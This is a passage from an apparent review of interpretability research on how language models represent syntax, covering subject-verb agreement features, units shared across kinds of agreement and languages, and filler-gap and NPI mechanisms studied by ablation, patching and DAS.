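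The plural features in Pythia also differed in meaning. One responded most to words for people, such as "men" and "teachers", another to objects, such as "lamps" and "trucks", and a third to words connected with art and religion. In each of the larger models, a single plural feature dominated in all three sentence types. Solinsky and Pakhomov suspect that their autoencoders split some features that belong together, so the division by meaning may come partly from the method. Their autoencoders also explained about as much of the variance in an untrained Pythia as in the trained one, so good reconstruction is not evidence that the features are meaningful.

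When Solinsky and Pakhomov raised the value of one feature on the last word of sentences with a relative clause, the model strongly favoured plural verbs. Without this intervention, though, the feature's value followed the noun inside the clause and not the main subject, so the model did not use it for agreement across the clause. A successful intervention was therefore not enough, and they also required a feature to take clearly different values, in unaltered sentences, for the two grammatical numbers it was supposed to distinguish. The gradient shortcut also missed important features in Pythia and failed on the embedding layers of both larger models, where they had to test every feature.

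They found three routes from noun to verb. When the verb directly follows its subject, as when "chase" follows "The man that the dogs", the model needs no attention head. When a phrase or clause separates the two, one route goes straight from the subject to the last word before the verb. Another goes through the word right after the subject, such as "that", and activates a fifth-layer feature for plural verbs. They found no important route through any other word.

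This last route ignores clause boundaries. When the main subject was plural, the model copied the plural-verb feature onto every word of the relative clause. This helps the model predict the main verb but interferes with verbs inside the clause. After "The boys that the mother", the next verb should be singular, but the feature makes a plural one more likely. Removing the feature from the last word strengthened the preference for the singular verb. The same kind of interference might explain why GPT-2 did worst on nested sentences with a singular inner subject between plural nouns. In linguistic theory, the number of "boys" does not affect the inner verb, so Pythia's route resembles a simpler rule that passes the plural number of the first noun to every word that follows.

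How the model selects the subject remains unexplained. Attention heads compare vectors called queries and keys to determine which words to read, and Solinsky and Pakhomov expected these vectors to contain a feature that marks a noun as the subject. They examined a head in the last layer that carries more than half of the connection between the main plural-noun feature and the main plural-verb feature. They removed 1,024 features from the head's query vector, one at a time, and 11.04% of the removals cut the connection by more than half, compared with 11.62% for random vectors. In their sentences with long-distance agreement, the subject is always the first noun, so the head could select it by word order alone.

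## Whether agreement is one category inside models

Linguists use the term "agreement" for more than subjects and verbs. English determiners agree with their nouns ("this key", "these keys"). Anaphors, words such as "himself" and "themselves", agree with the earlier phrase they refer to, so "The boys hurt themselves" is grammatical and "The boys hurt himself" is not. In all three cases the form of one word depends on the number, gender or person of another, and the same is true in many other languages. A model could still handle the three with unrelated mechanisms. If agreement is one category inside the model, some components should serve all three kinds, and altering them should disrupt all three.

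### Finding units that respond to errors

Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues searched for such components in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, first circulated in December 2025. They borrowed their method from neuroscientists, who locate the brain region for faces by comparing activity for faces with activity for other objects. To apply it to language models, they compared activity for the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences of BLiMP, which has 1,000 minimal pairs for each of 67 English phenomena. They used seven open models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters: GPT2-XL and one each from the Llama, Falcon, Phi, Gemma, DeepSeek and Mistral families.

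A unit in this study is one of the numbers in the residual stream after one layer. GPT2-XL has 48 layers and a vector of 1,600 numbers, so it has 76,800 units. For each phenomenon, the researchers recorded every unit at the last token of each sentence and discarded the sign. They then scored the unit with Welch's t-statistic, the difference between its two average magnitudes divided by the standard error of that difference:

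t = (m<sub>1</sub> − m<sub>2</sub>) / √(s<sub>1</sub>²/n + s<sub>2</sub>²/n)

If a unit's magnitude averages 2.0 on 1,000 grammatical sentences and 1.8 on their ungrammatical partners, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, the standard error of the difference is about 0.045 and t is about 4.5. The researchers kept the 1% of units with the highest t, which is 768 units in GPT2-XL.

A unit that responds to errors need not carry grammatical number. "The boys greet the guy" and "The boys greets the guy" have the same subject, so a unit that stored only the subject's number, as the LSTM's plural unit did until the verb, would have the same value in both sentences and a t of zero. The method would therefore miss it. The method finds units that respond to a wrong form, however the model detects the error.

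The selection is reliable. When Kryvosheieva and colleagues selected units separately on two halves of the sentence pairs, the two sets shared between 63% and 95% of their units, depending on the phenomenon. Two random sets of this size would share 1%. The researchers also took only grammatical sentences and labelled half "ungrammatical" at random, which gave an overlap of 1.03%. This control rules out units that are merely erratic, but it cannot rule out quirks of BLiMP's templates that distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, because random labels remove those too. Comparison with units selected on other collections, including the sentences of Linzen's and Gulordava's groups, is a more useful check, and the units for subject-verb agreement overlapped with these more than chance predicts.

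### How much the three kinds share

The table gives the average share of selected units that two phenomena have in common, across the seven models.

| Kind of agreement | With tests of the same kind | With other kinds of agreement | With other phenomena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner-noun | 68.9% | 22.1% | 8.2% |
| Subject-verb | 40.3% | 23.2% | 6.8% |
| Anaphor | 23.1% | 15.3% | 5.7% |

Tests within most of BLiMP's other categories shared far fewer units. Tests of quantifiers shared 2.1% of their units with one another and 3.0% with tests from other categories, so the method found no evidence that quantifiers form a single category inside models. No unit was in the top 1% for all 67 phenomena, and the most general one, in Gemma, was in the top 1% for 52. Kryvosheieva and colleagues conclude that models have no general units for syntax, but that agreement is a meaningful category inside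 them.

The high overlap between tests of the same kind partly reflects how similar the tests are. BLiMP has eight determiner-noun tests, which differ in whether the noun is irregular, whether an adjective comes between the determiner and the noun, and which of the two words changes. Two of these tests overlap by 86%, the most of any pair, which shows that the model responds similarly to "this keys" and "these key".

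The middle column may also reflect number rather than agreement. The two anaphor tests, one for number and one for gender, share 23.1% of their units, about as much as subject-verb agreement shares with the other kinds. A model that responded to any misplaced singular or plural, and separately to misplaced gender, might produce similar figures. Comparing the anaphor number test with subject-verb agreement and, separately, with the anaphor gender test would help to distinguish these explanations, but the published averages combine the two anaphor tests.

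A stricter baseline narrows the gap further. Kryvosheieva and colleagues replaced a noun or verb in the grammatical sentences with another of similar length and frequency, and checked by hand that the new sentences were odd only in meaning. Units selected on these pairs had a 13.3% overlap with the agreement units. That is more than agreement shares with other grammatical phenomena, and only two points less than anaphor agreement shares with other kinds of agreement. The researchers infer that the agreement units primarily capture syntax. The results for determiner and verb agreement, where the overlap exceeds this baseline by nine or ten points, support the inference better than those for anaphor agreement.

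Repeating the same search on new sentences does not return exactly the same units, so an overlap score needs a ceiling as well as a floor. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that subject-verb agreement circuits extracted with common nouns differed from those extracted with rare ones. But the two overlapped about as much as circuits from repeated draws of equally common nouns, so the apparent difference was noise from the extraction. In the BLiMP study, the ceiling is the split-half overlap of 63% to 95%, and different kinds of agreement overlap far less than that.

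Even a high overlap would not show that two phenomena use the same representation. Suppose a model has two units and represents wrong verbs along the direction (1, 1) and wrong determiners along (1, −1). Both units would rank at the top for both phenomena, so the overlap would be 100%, but the directions are perpendicular, and a swap along one would leave the other unchanged. Conversely, two phenomena could share one direction spread over so many units that none reaches the top 1%. Kryvosheieva and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss distributed representations and structure that does not line up with single units.

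### What the ablation tested

Overlap alone is not evidence that the shared units directly affect the model's behaviour. The researchers claim that the units they selected have a causal role, and they tested this by ablation. They used 500 sentence pairs to select the units, set those units to zero, and measured how often the model still preferred the grammatical sentence in the other 500 pairs. The table shows the average fall in accuracy, in percentage points, over all phenomena and models.

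| Units removed | Selected units | Random units | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5%, set to zero | 5.34 | 0.97 | 4.37 |
| 1%, set to zero | 7.61 | 1.68 | 5.93 |
| 5%, set to zero | 15.17 | 12.72 | 2.45 |
| 1%, set to an average value | 7.88 | 5.82 | 2.06 |

The units selected for a phenomenon affect behaviour on that phenomenon in at least some models. Removing them lowered performance by 20.9 points in Gemma and 12.7 in Mistral, but by an average of only 3.9 in the other five models, including 0.8 in DeepSeek. When 5% of units were removed, removing random units did nearly as much damage as removing the selected ones. Removing the selected units did not do significantly more damage for phenomena whose units were more consistent.

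The last row is a weak check on the others. This kind of ablation usually sets each unit to its own average value, so that the network still receives typical values. Kryvosheieva and colleagues instead describe a single average over all units and layers. In five of the seven models that average is almost zero, so the intervention is nearly the same as setting the units to zero.

None of this tests the claim that agreement is one category. Each ablation removed the units for one phenomenon and measured accuracy on the same phenomenon. A test would remove the units selected for determiner agreement and measure accuracy on verb agreement, or remove only the units shared by both. The comparison should be with units selected for something else, such as quantifiers, because random units are a weak baseline. The researchers say that this work remains to be done and call their analyses "primarily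 correlational".

Such an ablation would show only that agreement needs the shared units. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* distinguishes this necessity from sufficiency. A component is sufficient if replacing its activations with those from a sentence with the other grammatical number has roughly the same effect as changing the subject itself. Units that merely help the model process a sentence could pass the ablation test but would fail this one.

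### Russian, Chinese and a 57-language comparison

Kryvosheieva and colleagues repeated the overlap analysis in Gemma with Russian and Chinese benchmarks built like BLiMP. In Russian, verbs agree with subjects, and adjectives agree with nouns in number, gender and case. Chinese has no subject-verb agreement, so its benchmark tests pronouns and classifiers, which are words that stand between a numeral and a noun and are chosen according to properties of the noun such as animacy and shape.

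| Kind of agreement | Same kind | Other kinds, same language | Other phenomena, same language | English agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian anaphor | 45.9% | 26.3% | 16.6% | 10.4% |
| Russian noun phrase | 39.3% | 26.3% | 19.2% | 11.1% |
| Russian floating quantifier | 25.1% | 24.3% | 17.1% | 10.9% |
| Russian subject-predicate | 21.4% | 22.3% | 15.6% | 9.4% |
| Chinese anaphor number | 31.8% | 2.1% | 1.2% | 1.0% |
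| Chinese classifier-noun | 10.9% | 0.5% | 2.1% | 4.0% |
| Chinese anaphor gender | 8.6% | 2.5% | 1.5% | 0.9% |

The Russian results resemble the English ones, but the gap between agreement and other phenomena is smaller. The Chinese results do not support the researchers' claim that different kinds of agreement again draw on overlapping units. Each kind is internally consistent, but the overlap between kinds is close to the 1% expected by chance, and classifiers share fewer units with other agreement than with unrelated phenomena. This would be expected if the English and Russian overlap came from grammatical number and gender, which Chinese classifiers do not mark. It is harder to explain if models have a general category of agreement.

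For a broader comparison, the researchers used MultiBLiMP, a benchmark with minimal pairs for subject-verb number agreement in 90 languages. In Gemma, Czech and Serbo-Croatian shared 71.8% of their agreement units, while Tamil and Breton shared none. For 57 languages with complete entries in a database of grammatical features, the researchers compared each language pair's grammatical similarity with its overlap in units. The rank correlation over 1,586 language pairs was 0.46, so languages with similar syntax tend to share more units.

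The correlation is moderate, and similar languages share more than syntax. Czech and Serbo-Croatian, for example, also share vocabulary and word endings, which could lead a model to process their sentences with the same units. The reported p-value, about 10<sup>−83</sup>, was calculated as if the language pairs were independent, although each language appears in dozens of them.

### Moving number from one language to another

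Researchers who intervene on language models have found more sharing between languages in some components than in others. In *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, Mueller, Xia and Linzen (2022) extended the mediation analysis of GPT-2 to XGLM, a multilingual model that predicts the next word, and to multilingual BERT. They ranked neurons by indirect effect and compared the top 30 across English, French, German, Dutch and Finnish.

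Within English, agreement in different sentence structures shared many of these neurons. They barely overlapped with the neurons behind familiar word pairs ("coaxial cable") or plausible descriptions ("red apple"), a clearer separation from vocabulary than in the BLiMP study. Across languages, XGLM's overlap was above chance but far lower than within a language, and multilingual BERT's was mostly indistinguishable from chance. Mueller and colleagues conclude that most agreement neurons are language-specific, although four of their five languages are closely related.

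Thirty neurons are a small part of the mechanism, however. XGLM has 25,600 neurons, and the effect on simple agreement peaked when the researchers changed from 16.5% (English) to 37.5% (Dutch) of them at once. For agreement across a relative clause, almost every additional group of neurons increased the effect. The languages could therefore differ in their top 30 neurons and still share much of the rest.

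In *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024) looked for a direction instead of neurons and got a different answer. They studied Gemma 2B on English and Spanish sentences with a relative clause between subject and verb. In both languages, activation patching identified the same attention head in layer 13 as the main source of number information at the last word. The head's output lay mostly along one direction, with singular subjects on one side and plural subjects on the other. A single neuron in the same layer's feed-forward block responded to that direction and promoted singular or plural verbs.

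The researchers then took the direction from the English sentences and added it to the head's output on Spanish ones. This made the model predict plural verbs for singular subjects, and subtracting the direction had the opposite effect. The model's other top predictions stayed mostly the same. Unlike the unit overlaps, this experiment showed that the English number variable produced the predicted change in Spanish. Ferrando and Costa-jussà found a similar head in two other Gemma models, though in Gemma 2 2B the English direction fully reversed the Spanish verb only for plural subjects. They caution that English and Spanish are closely related and that other model families may differ.

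In *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026) patched attention heads in 29 languages and five model families, using prompts that ask for a verb's conjugation after a given pronoun. They mapped how much each head mattered and correlated the maps between languages. Languages whose verbs change with the subject had similar maps, while languages whose verbs stay the same had maps that resembled neither these nor one another. The English map was closer to those of the conjugating languages in the third-person singular, where the verb takes "-s", than in the persons where the verb has no ending. Shared vocabulary cannot easily explain this difference, because both conditions use English. But the prompts resemble grammar exercises more than ordinary sentences, and the study covers only cases the models got right.

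Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) make the broadest claim of sharing across languages in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*. They trained sparse autoencoders on the middle layer of Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B and looked for features of number, gender, tense and other categories in 23 languages. For each category and language, they trained a probe and took the 32 features with the largest effect on its answer. Up to half of these features were the same across languages. In Llama, removing every feature shared by at least two languages lowered the probes' average accuracy to 61%, and removing only the most widely shared quarter of those features lowered it to 64%.

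These ablations show what the probes depend on, but the model may depend on something else. Brinkmann and colleagues noticed that some features with a large effect on a probe had no similar effect on the text the model produced. They therefore also changed one feature at a time while the model translated between English, French, German and Turkish. This often changed the number, gender or tense of the translation and seldom disturbed the other two. The method had to be tuned for each concept and language, often with values far outside the normal range, and it sometimes produced nonsense.

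The translation experiment comes closest to testing whether one number feature controls several kinds of agreement, since a plural translation may need a plural determiner, noun and verb. But the researchers scored each translation with a probe that sums the activations of all its words. The score shows that the translation became more plural overall, but not whether the determiner and verb changed together.

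## Filler-gap dependencies across constructions

Agreement links two words that are both in the sentence, but a filler-gap dependency links a word or phrase to a position where no word appears, so a network has to learn something about that empty position. English has many constructions with such a gap. "I know who the man liked" contains an embedded question, and "the boy who the man liked" contains a relative clause. "It was the boy that the man liked" is a cleft, which splits a simple statement to single out one part of it. "Actually, the boy the man liked" is a topicalization, which puts the object at the front. These constructions look different and serve different purposes, but in each of them the object of "liked" comes earlier than usual and its normal place is empty.

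Many linguistic theories treat the filler-gap dependencies in questions, clefts and topicalizations as one dependency, partly because they obey the same restrictions. For example, the gap cannot be inside a relative clause, so both the cleft "It is these snacks that Mary bought the bag that carried" and the topicalization "These snacks, Mary bought the bag that carried" are unacceptable. If a network works as these theories suggest, it should have one representation of a filler that still needs its gap, and changing that representation should have the same effect in every construction. A network that learned each construction separately could get the same sentences right without a shared representation. The two kinds of network should differ most on rare constructions, because only the first could apply what it learned from questions, which are common, to topicalization.

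### Measuring the dependency with four sentences

Wilcox, Levy and colleagues (2018), in *What do RNN Language Models Learn about Filler-Gap Dependencies?*, tested LSTMs on sets of four sentences that cross two factors, the presence of a filler and the presence of a gap:

- (a) I know that the lion devoured a gazelle at sunrise. (no filler, no gap)
- (b) I know what the lion devoured a gazelle at sunrise. (filler, no gap)
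- (c) I know that the lion devoured at sunrise. (no filler, gap)
- (d) I know what the lion devoured at sunrise. (filler, gap)

Only (a) and (d) are grammatical. If a network has learned the dependency, "what" should make an ordinary object more surprising and a missing object less surprising. The wh-licensing interaction combines the two effects, with S for the surprisal of the words from the gap position onwards:

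interaction = [S(b) − S(a)] − [S(d) − S(c)]

Suppose the surprisals are 20 bits for (a), 23 for (b), 18 for (c) and 13 for (d). The filler adds 3 bits when there is an object and removes 5 when there is none, so the interaction is 3 − (−5) = 8 bits. If "what" were just an unusual word that made everything after it 2 bits more surprising, (b) would be 22 and (d) would be 20, and the interaction would be 2 − 2 = 0. The measure therefore cancels any effect of the filler that does not depend on the gap. However, it can be positive even when a network has learned only half of the dependency. For example, if "what" made a missing object 5 bits less surprising but had no effect on an ordinary object, the interaction would still be 5.

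Wilcox and colleagues measured surprisal both at the words immediately after the gap and over the rest of the embedded clause. The second measurement is necessary because sentence (b) can still be completed grammatically after "a gazelle", as in "I know what the lion devoured a gazelle with". The surprisal may therefore be spread over the remaining words.

The English network from Gulordava's group and Google's larger LSTM both had a significant interaction between filler and gap for gaps in subject position, in object position and after a preposition. A model that counts sequences of up to five words had an interaction of exactly zero, as expected when the filler lies outside its window. Lengthening the subject by 8 to 12 words, as in "your new friend from the south of France who only just arrived last week", did not consistently weaken the interaction in the LSTMs. The LSTMs were also sensitive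 to the rule that one filler normally goes with one gap. In "I know what devoured at sunrise", where both the subject and the object are missing, the interaction was significantly smaller than with a single gap. *What Syntactic Structures block Dependencies in RNN Language Models?* (2019) reports that such networks can also carry the dependency through repeated embedded clauses.

These results are good evidence that LSTMs learn the dependency in embedded questions, but they don't cover other constructions. Wilcox and colleagues also treat the dependency only as a matter of which words permit a gap, so a network could pass the test without representing "what" as the thing the lion ate.

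### Teaching a network one construction at a time

If constructions share a representation, extra training on one should help with the others. Howitt, Nair and colleagues (2024), in *Generalizations across filler-gap dependencies in neural language models*, tested this by retraining the English network from Gulordava's group with 864 clefts and cleft-like sentences added to its roughly 3 million training sentences. Half of the added sentences had a filler and a gap, and half had neither, as in "It is apparent that Mary bought cheese today". They then compared the new network with the original on embedded questions, clefts, topicalization and tough-movement, the construction in "These snacks are tough to buy here".

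Howitt and colleagues code the interaction so that a negative value means success. The original network already had a negative interaction for embedded questions, clefts and tough-movement, but not for topicalization. Adding clefts to the training data hardly changed this. The interaction went from −0.95 to −1.02 for clefts, from −0.91 to −0.95 for embedded questions, and from −1.89 to −1.88 for tough-movement, and it still had the wrong sign for topicalization.

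They also trained a network with 864 topicalization sentences added to its training data, again half with a gap and half without. Even then, the network learned that a missing object is less surprising after a fronted phrase, but not that an object is more surprising there. "The cheese" was less surprising to the network in "The snacks, Mary bought the cheese last week" than in "In fact, Mary bought the cheese last week", although only the second is grammatical. This may be because "snacks" makes "cheese" more likely regardless of the grammar.

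Howitt and colleagues conclude that the network learns each construction separately and relies on surface patterns. The experiment with clefts gives only limited support for this, because the network already handled simple clefts well and improved little on them, so there was little improvement to transfer. The results for topicalization are stronger evidence, since a network with one representation for all these constructions should not need separate training on topicalization, which is so similar to clefting. The added clefts affected one other construction, tough-movement, where they made the network less sensitive to islands. This suggests that constructions can interfere with each other through superficial similarities.

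The network was an LSTM, and the added sentences made up about 0.03% of its training data. GPT-2 Small had largely the same pattern of successes and failures before any retraining, but Howitt and colleagues lacked the computing power to retrain it. Their method also measures what a network learns from new examples, and a finished network could use the same internal machinery for several constructions even if it needed many examples to connect each construction to that machinery.

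### Moving a filler from one construction to another

Boguraev and colleagues looked for shared machinery by intervening on trained transformers. They used DAS to find a direction in the residual stream that distinguishes sentences with a filler from those without, and then swapped activity along this direction in other constructions. In the Pythia models of 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, they tested seven constructions. Each has a template that differs in one place between the two versions of the sentence:

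| Construction | With a filler | Without a filler | Next words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded question ("know") | I know who the man liked | I know that the man liked | "." / "him" |
| Embedded question ("wonder") | I wonder who the man liked | I wonder if the man liked | "." / "him" |
| Main-clause question | Who did the man like | Did the man like | "?" / "him" |
| Relative clause | The boy who the man liked | The boy and the man liked | "was" / "him" |
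| Cleft | It was the boy that the man liked | It was clear that the man liked | "." / "the boy" |
| Pseudo-cleft | Who the man liked | That the man liked | "was" / "it" |
| Topicalization | Actually, the boy the man liked | Actually, the man liked | "." / "the boy" |

A swap succeeds if it makes the model continue "I know that the man liked" as if "that" were "who". In the first experiment, Boguraev and colleagues trained directions on six of the constructions and tested them on the seventh.

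The directions transferred to constructions outside their training sets. At every position in the single-clause sentences, their ODDS scores on these constructions were significantly higher than on the two controls, subject-verb agreement and the choice between transitive and intransitive verbs. Results were similar in all three models. A direction that only made "him" less likely would work in four of the seven templates, but it would also work on the transitivity control, where the directions transferred little.

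### Animacy, frequency and the weaker cases

Boguraev and colleagues built a second version of each template with an inanimate filler, such as "I know what the man built". In most accounts of English filler-gap constructions, it makes no difference whether the filler is a person or a thing. In the models, it made a large difference. Their regression implies the following average scores in the 1.4-billion-parameter model:

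| Position of the swap | Trained construction, same animacy | Trained construction, other animacy | New construction, same animacy | New construction, other animacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filler | 4.0 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| "the" | 4.0 | 2.6 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| Subject noun | 3.0 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Verb | 11.6 | 7.1 | 10.8 | 6.8 |

Changing the animacy reduced the score more than changing the construction did at every position except "the", where the two effects were about equal. At the verb, whether the construction was in the training set made no significant difference. Boguraev and colleagues compare the effect of animacy to the "lexical boost" in psycholinguistics, where people reuse a sentence structure more readily when the words are repeated too. The comparison is plausible, but the two versions of a template differ in more than animacy. "Who", "liked" and "him" become "what", "built"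 and "it", so the lower scores may simply mean that the directions work less well with different words.

The constructions also varied in how well they gave and received transfer. In a second experiment, Boguraev and colleagues trained directions on one construction at a time and tested each on all the others. They compared the results with how often the constructions occur in a collection of 16,622 sentences from the web:

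| Construction | Occurrences |
|---|---|
| Relative clauses | 504 |
| Embedded questions | 308 |
| Main-clause questions | 82 |
| Clefts | 20 |
| Pseudo-clefts | 6 |
| Topicalization | 6 |

Rarer constructions tended to receive more transfer, and common ones had a weak tendency to give more. Boguraev and colleagues infer that a model develops robust mechanisms for constructions that are common enough in its training data, then uses these to process similar but rare ones. On this view, embedded questions and relative clauses did worst in the first experiment because the model processes them with their own mechanisms and doesn't rely on those of other constructions.

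Two constructions did not fit the pattern. Relative clauses are the most common but gave little transfer, and topicalization is one of the rarest but received little. Boguraev and colleagues attribute both exceptions to grammatical differences from the other constructions. Relative clauses are the only construction tested that attaches to a noun, and topicalization is the only one with a whole phrase as its filler and no question word. In a regression, transfer was greater between constructions that shared features such as the type of filler or the kind of word they depend on. But with only six frequency counts and two exceptions, grammatical similarity could explain almost any result. The data are also consistent with the model having learned relative clauses largely separately.

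### Sentences with two clauses

Linguists expect a filler-gap dependency to cross clause boundaries. In "I know who the nurse said that the man liked", the filler "who" is the object of "liked", the second verb after it. Boguraev and colleagues therefore took directions trained on single-clause sentences and applied them to two-clause versions of the same constructions.

The swaps worked at "who", "the" and "nurse", where a model reading from left to right has no evidence yet that a second clause is coming. The scores fell at "said", stayed low through "that" and the second "the", and rose again towards "liked", where transfer was clearly above chance. Boguraev and colleagues attribute the drop to the new kind of verb, since "said" can introduce a clause and "liked" normally does not. They conclude that transfer between the clauses is not strong.

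The way they matched positions may exaggerate the failure. They applied the direction trained at the verb of a single-clause sentence to both "said" and "liked". In the single-clause sentences, the gap comes right after the verb, so the direction may encode something like "a gap comes next". That would be the wrong representation after "said", where the model has to keep the filler for later. A single mechanism that first carries the filler and then releases it could therefore produce the drop. This would fit the behavioural evidence that LSTMs carry the dependency across many clauses, although we can't infer a transformer's mechanism from an LSTM's behaviour.

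### Three attention heads in Pythia 1B

Swapping vectors in the residual stream can show which word and layer hold information, but not which components put it there. Two constructions could produce similar vectors using different attention heads. Kumon and Yanaka (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, therefore patched individual heads and feed-forward blocks, using the same seven constructions with a wider vocabulary and several possible next words for each. Their control sentences were about capital cities, such as "Paris is the capital of", because the next word in these also depends on an earlier word, but not through grammar.

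In Pythia 1B, three heads made the largest contributions to the prediction at the verb in all seven constructions. They are heads 7.5, 7.6 and 9.2, where the first number is the layer and the second is the head, both counted from zero. Patching suggests the following sequence:

1. In the early layers, feed-forward blocks process the filler at its own position.
2. In the middle layers, the three heads move information about the filler to the verb.
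3. In the later layers, feed-forward blocks at the verb turn this information into a prediction.

The control sentences had a different pattern. In 20 natural sentences with embedded questions, patching identified the same three heads. The larger Pythia models and two Gemma 3 models also used a small, shared set of heads. These heads were in earlier layers in the models with more layers.

The embedded questions and relative clauses that differed from the other constructions in Boguraev and colleagues' experiment therefore use the same heads as the others, at least in Pythia 1B. As with the units shared by different kinds of agreement, this does not show that they use the same representation, because one head could carry the filler of a question and the filler of a relative clause along different directions. Patching therefore provides better evidence about which heads carry the filler, and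 DAS about how they represent it.

Kumon and Yanaka also followed the mechanism through training. The residual-stream scores for embedded questions were close to their final level by step 4,000 of 143,000, while those for pseudo-clefts were still below theirs at step 10,000. Both constructions eventually reached the same pattern. The delay fits the frequency account, but if pseudo-clefts could simply borrow the mechanism for questions, they should have worked as soon as it was in place. The model apparently also had to learn from examples that a sentence beginning "Who the man liked" requires that mechanism.

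To test whether the heads matter beyond the templates, Kumon and Yanaka multiplied the output of all three by a factor between 0.8 and 1.5 and ran the model on BLiMP. On the filler-gap tests, amplifying the heads improved accuracy, or left it unchanged where it was already near its maximum. Accuracy also rose on gaps in subject position and after prepositions, even though they had found the heads using only object gaps.

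Performance also improved on other parts of the benchmark, including islands, quantifiers, NPIs and binding (the relation between words such as "himself" and the phrases they refer to). For subject-verb agreement, all the gains came from sentences with an attractor in a prepositional phrase or relative clause. In a related test, Gemma 3 1B judged whether one sentence follows from another, on a benchmark designed to expose reliance on superficial cues. Amplifying the filler-gap heads raised its accuracy from 52.3% to 54.9%, where guessing would give 50%.

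### What happened to DAS on new words

Kumon and Yanaka repeated the DAS experiment with stricter tests. As in the 2025 study, they trained each direction on all the constructions but one. They then tested it on two sets of sentences from the omitted construction. The first set used the vocabulary of the training sentences, and the second used entirely different words in a different template. The DAS directions did not generalise to the second set, while the patching scores were similar on both sets. DAS also overestimated the role of the later layers. Changing the learning rate and the length of training made little difference.

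The comparison somewhat favours patching. Patching replaces everything that differs between the two runs, so nothing in it can overfit. DAS tests a more specific hypothesis, that one direction in activation space carries the filler whatever the words are, and the results on the new sentences contradicted it. Kumon and Yanaka changed the vocabulary and the template together, so their result does not show which change caused the failure.

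The main conclusion of the 2025 study still holds in a weaker form. Patching, a different method applied to more varied sentences, supports the claim that filler-gap constructions share machinery. The claim that Boguraev and colleagues found the variable itself is much less secure, since a filler-gap dependency, as linguists define it, applies to any noun and any suitable verb. Their tests with the other animacy used new fillers and verbs, but Kumon and Yanaka point out that some of the next words overlapped with those in training. The more detailed findings about animacy, frequency and which constructions give or receive transfer are the most open to doubt, because they all depend on the size of DAS scores. The effect of animacy may be a milder case of the same overfitting.

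### Negative polarity items as a contrast

NPIs such as "any" also depend on an earlier word and occur in a wide range of constructions. Besides negative sentences, "any" can appear after "if", "only" or "rarely", in questions, and in clauses that follow a superlative. According to a well-known theory, NPIs are acceptable in downward monotone positions, which allow inferences from general to specific. The position of "cookies" in "Mary didn't eat cookies" is downward monotone because the sentence implies "Mary didn't eat chocolate cookies". Without the negation it is not, since "Mary ate cookies" does not imply "Mary ate chocolate cookies". People who find the inference more plausible also find the NPI more acceptable.

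In *Language Models Use Monotonicity to Assess NPI Licensing*, Jumelet, Denić and colleagues (2021) argue that LSTMs also use monotonicity to judge where NPIs are allowed. They trained linear probes to tell downward monotone contexts from others, using the network's activity just before the NPI. Probes trained and tested on a mix of nine kinds of context were 97% accurate. When the researchers trained probes on eight kinds and tested them on the ninth, accuracy was above 90% for adverbs, "only", embedded questions and both kinds of negation, but 81% for conditionals, 80% for simple questions, 78% for quantifiers and 66% for superlatives.

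A probe could succeed by detecting that the network predicts "any" or "ever" next. To rule this out, Jumelet and colleagues trained networks on text from which they had removed every sentence with an NPI. The probes still reached 95% on the mixed contexts, so the networks had learned the distinction from other evidence. Jumelet and colleagues also removed NPIs from one kind of context at a time, and found that the networks could still extend their NPI predictions to that context. These results are better evidence of a general category than most probing studies provide, although the researchers did not alter the category inside the network to see whether its NPI predictions changed.

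Kumon and Yanaka patched Pythia 1B on eight kinds of negative polarity item (NPI) context and found no single mechanism across them. For a negative determiner, as in "No student", the information reached the last word through attention heads in earlier layers than in other contexts. For conditionals and superlatives, the most important heads and feed-forward blocks at the last word also differed from those in other contexts.

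To obtain these scores, they had to change ODDS, which usually compares two possible next words in one sentence. Because "some" is grammatical with or without negation, a comparison of "any" with "some" would depend on which alternative the researcher chose. They instead compared the probability of the NPI between the two sentences. Suppose that, without patching, "any" has a probability of 0.1 after "No student have liked" and 0.001 after the same words with "The" in place of "No". If patching from the first sentence into the second raises the second probability to 0.02, and patching in the other direction lowers the first to 0.01, the score is ln[(0.1/0.001) × (0.02/0.01)] = ln 200, or about 5.3.

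Kumon and Yanaka suggest that NPI licensing combines syntax with meaning, and that the combination varies between contexts. Their result counts against a single monotonicity mechanism in transformers, but it does not directly contradict the findings of Jumelet and colleagues, who examined what an LSTM represents just before the NPI. Kumon and Yanaka instead examined which components carry information in a transformer. A transformer could use different heads for "no" and "if" and still arrive at a common representation of "downward monotone". Swapping such a representation between contexts would test this, but neither study reports doing so.

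Linguistic theory is also less uniform for NPIs than for filler-gap dependencies. Some linguists argue that NPIs differ in how strong a licensing context they need, and that some licensing contexts, such as questions, are not downward monotone. The probes transferred worst to superlatives, one of the contexts where Kumon and Yanaka found different components. A network with several mechanisms for NPIs may therefore be closer to the linguistic facts than a network with one.

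### Learning the dependency from a child's share of text

The Pythia models learned from far more text than any child hears. In *Filling in the Mechanisms*, Desai and Nair (2026) asked whether a shared representation also develops from less text. They used a model with the GPT-2 Small architecture trained on the BabyLM corpus, about 100 million words chosen to approximate what an English-speaking child encounters by about age 12. The corpus includes children's speech, television subtitles and simplified Wikipedia articles. At 19 points in the first 100 million tokens of training, they trained DAS directions on questions such as "What did the student read" and on topicalization, and tested each direction on both constructions.

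The average scores rose from about 0.8 at 1 million tokens to about 3 at 10 million, and above 8 after about 50 million. At 100 million tokens they were:

| Trained on | Tested on questions | Tested on topicalization |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 10.6 | 6.2 |
| Topicalization | 7.8 | 9.8 |

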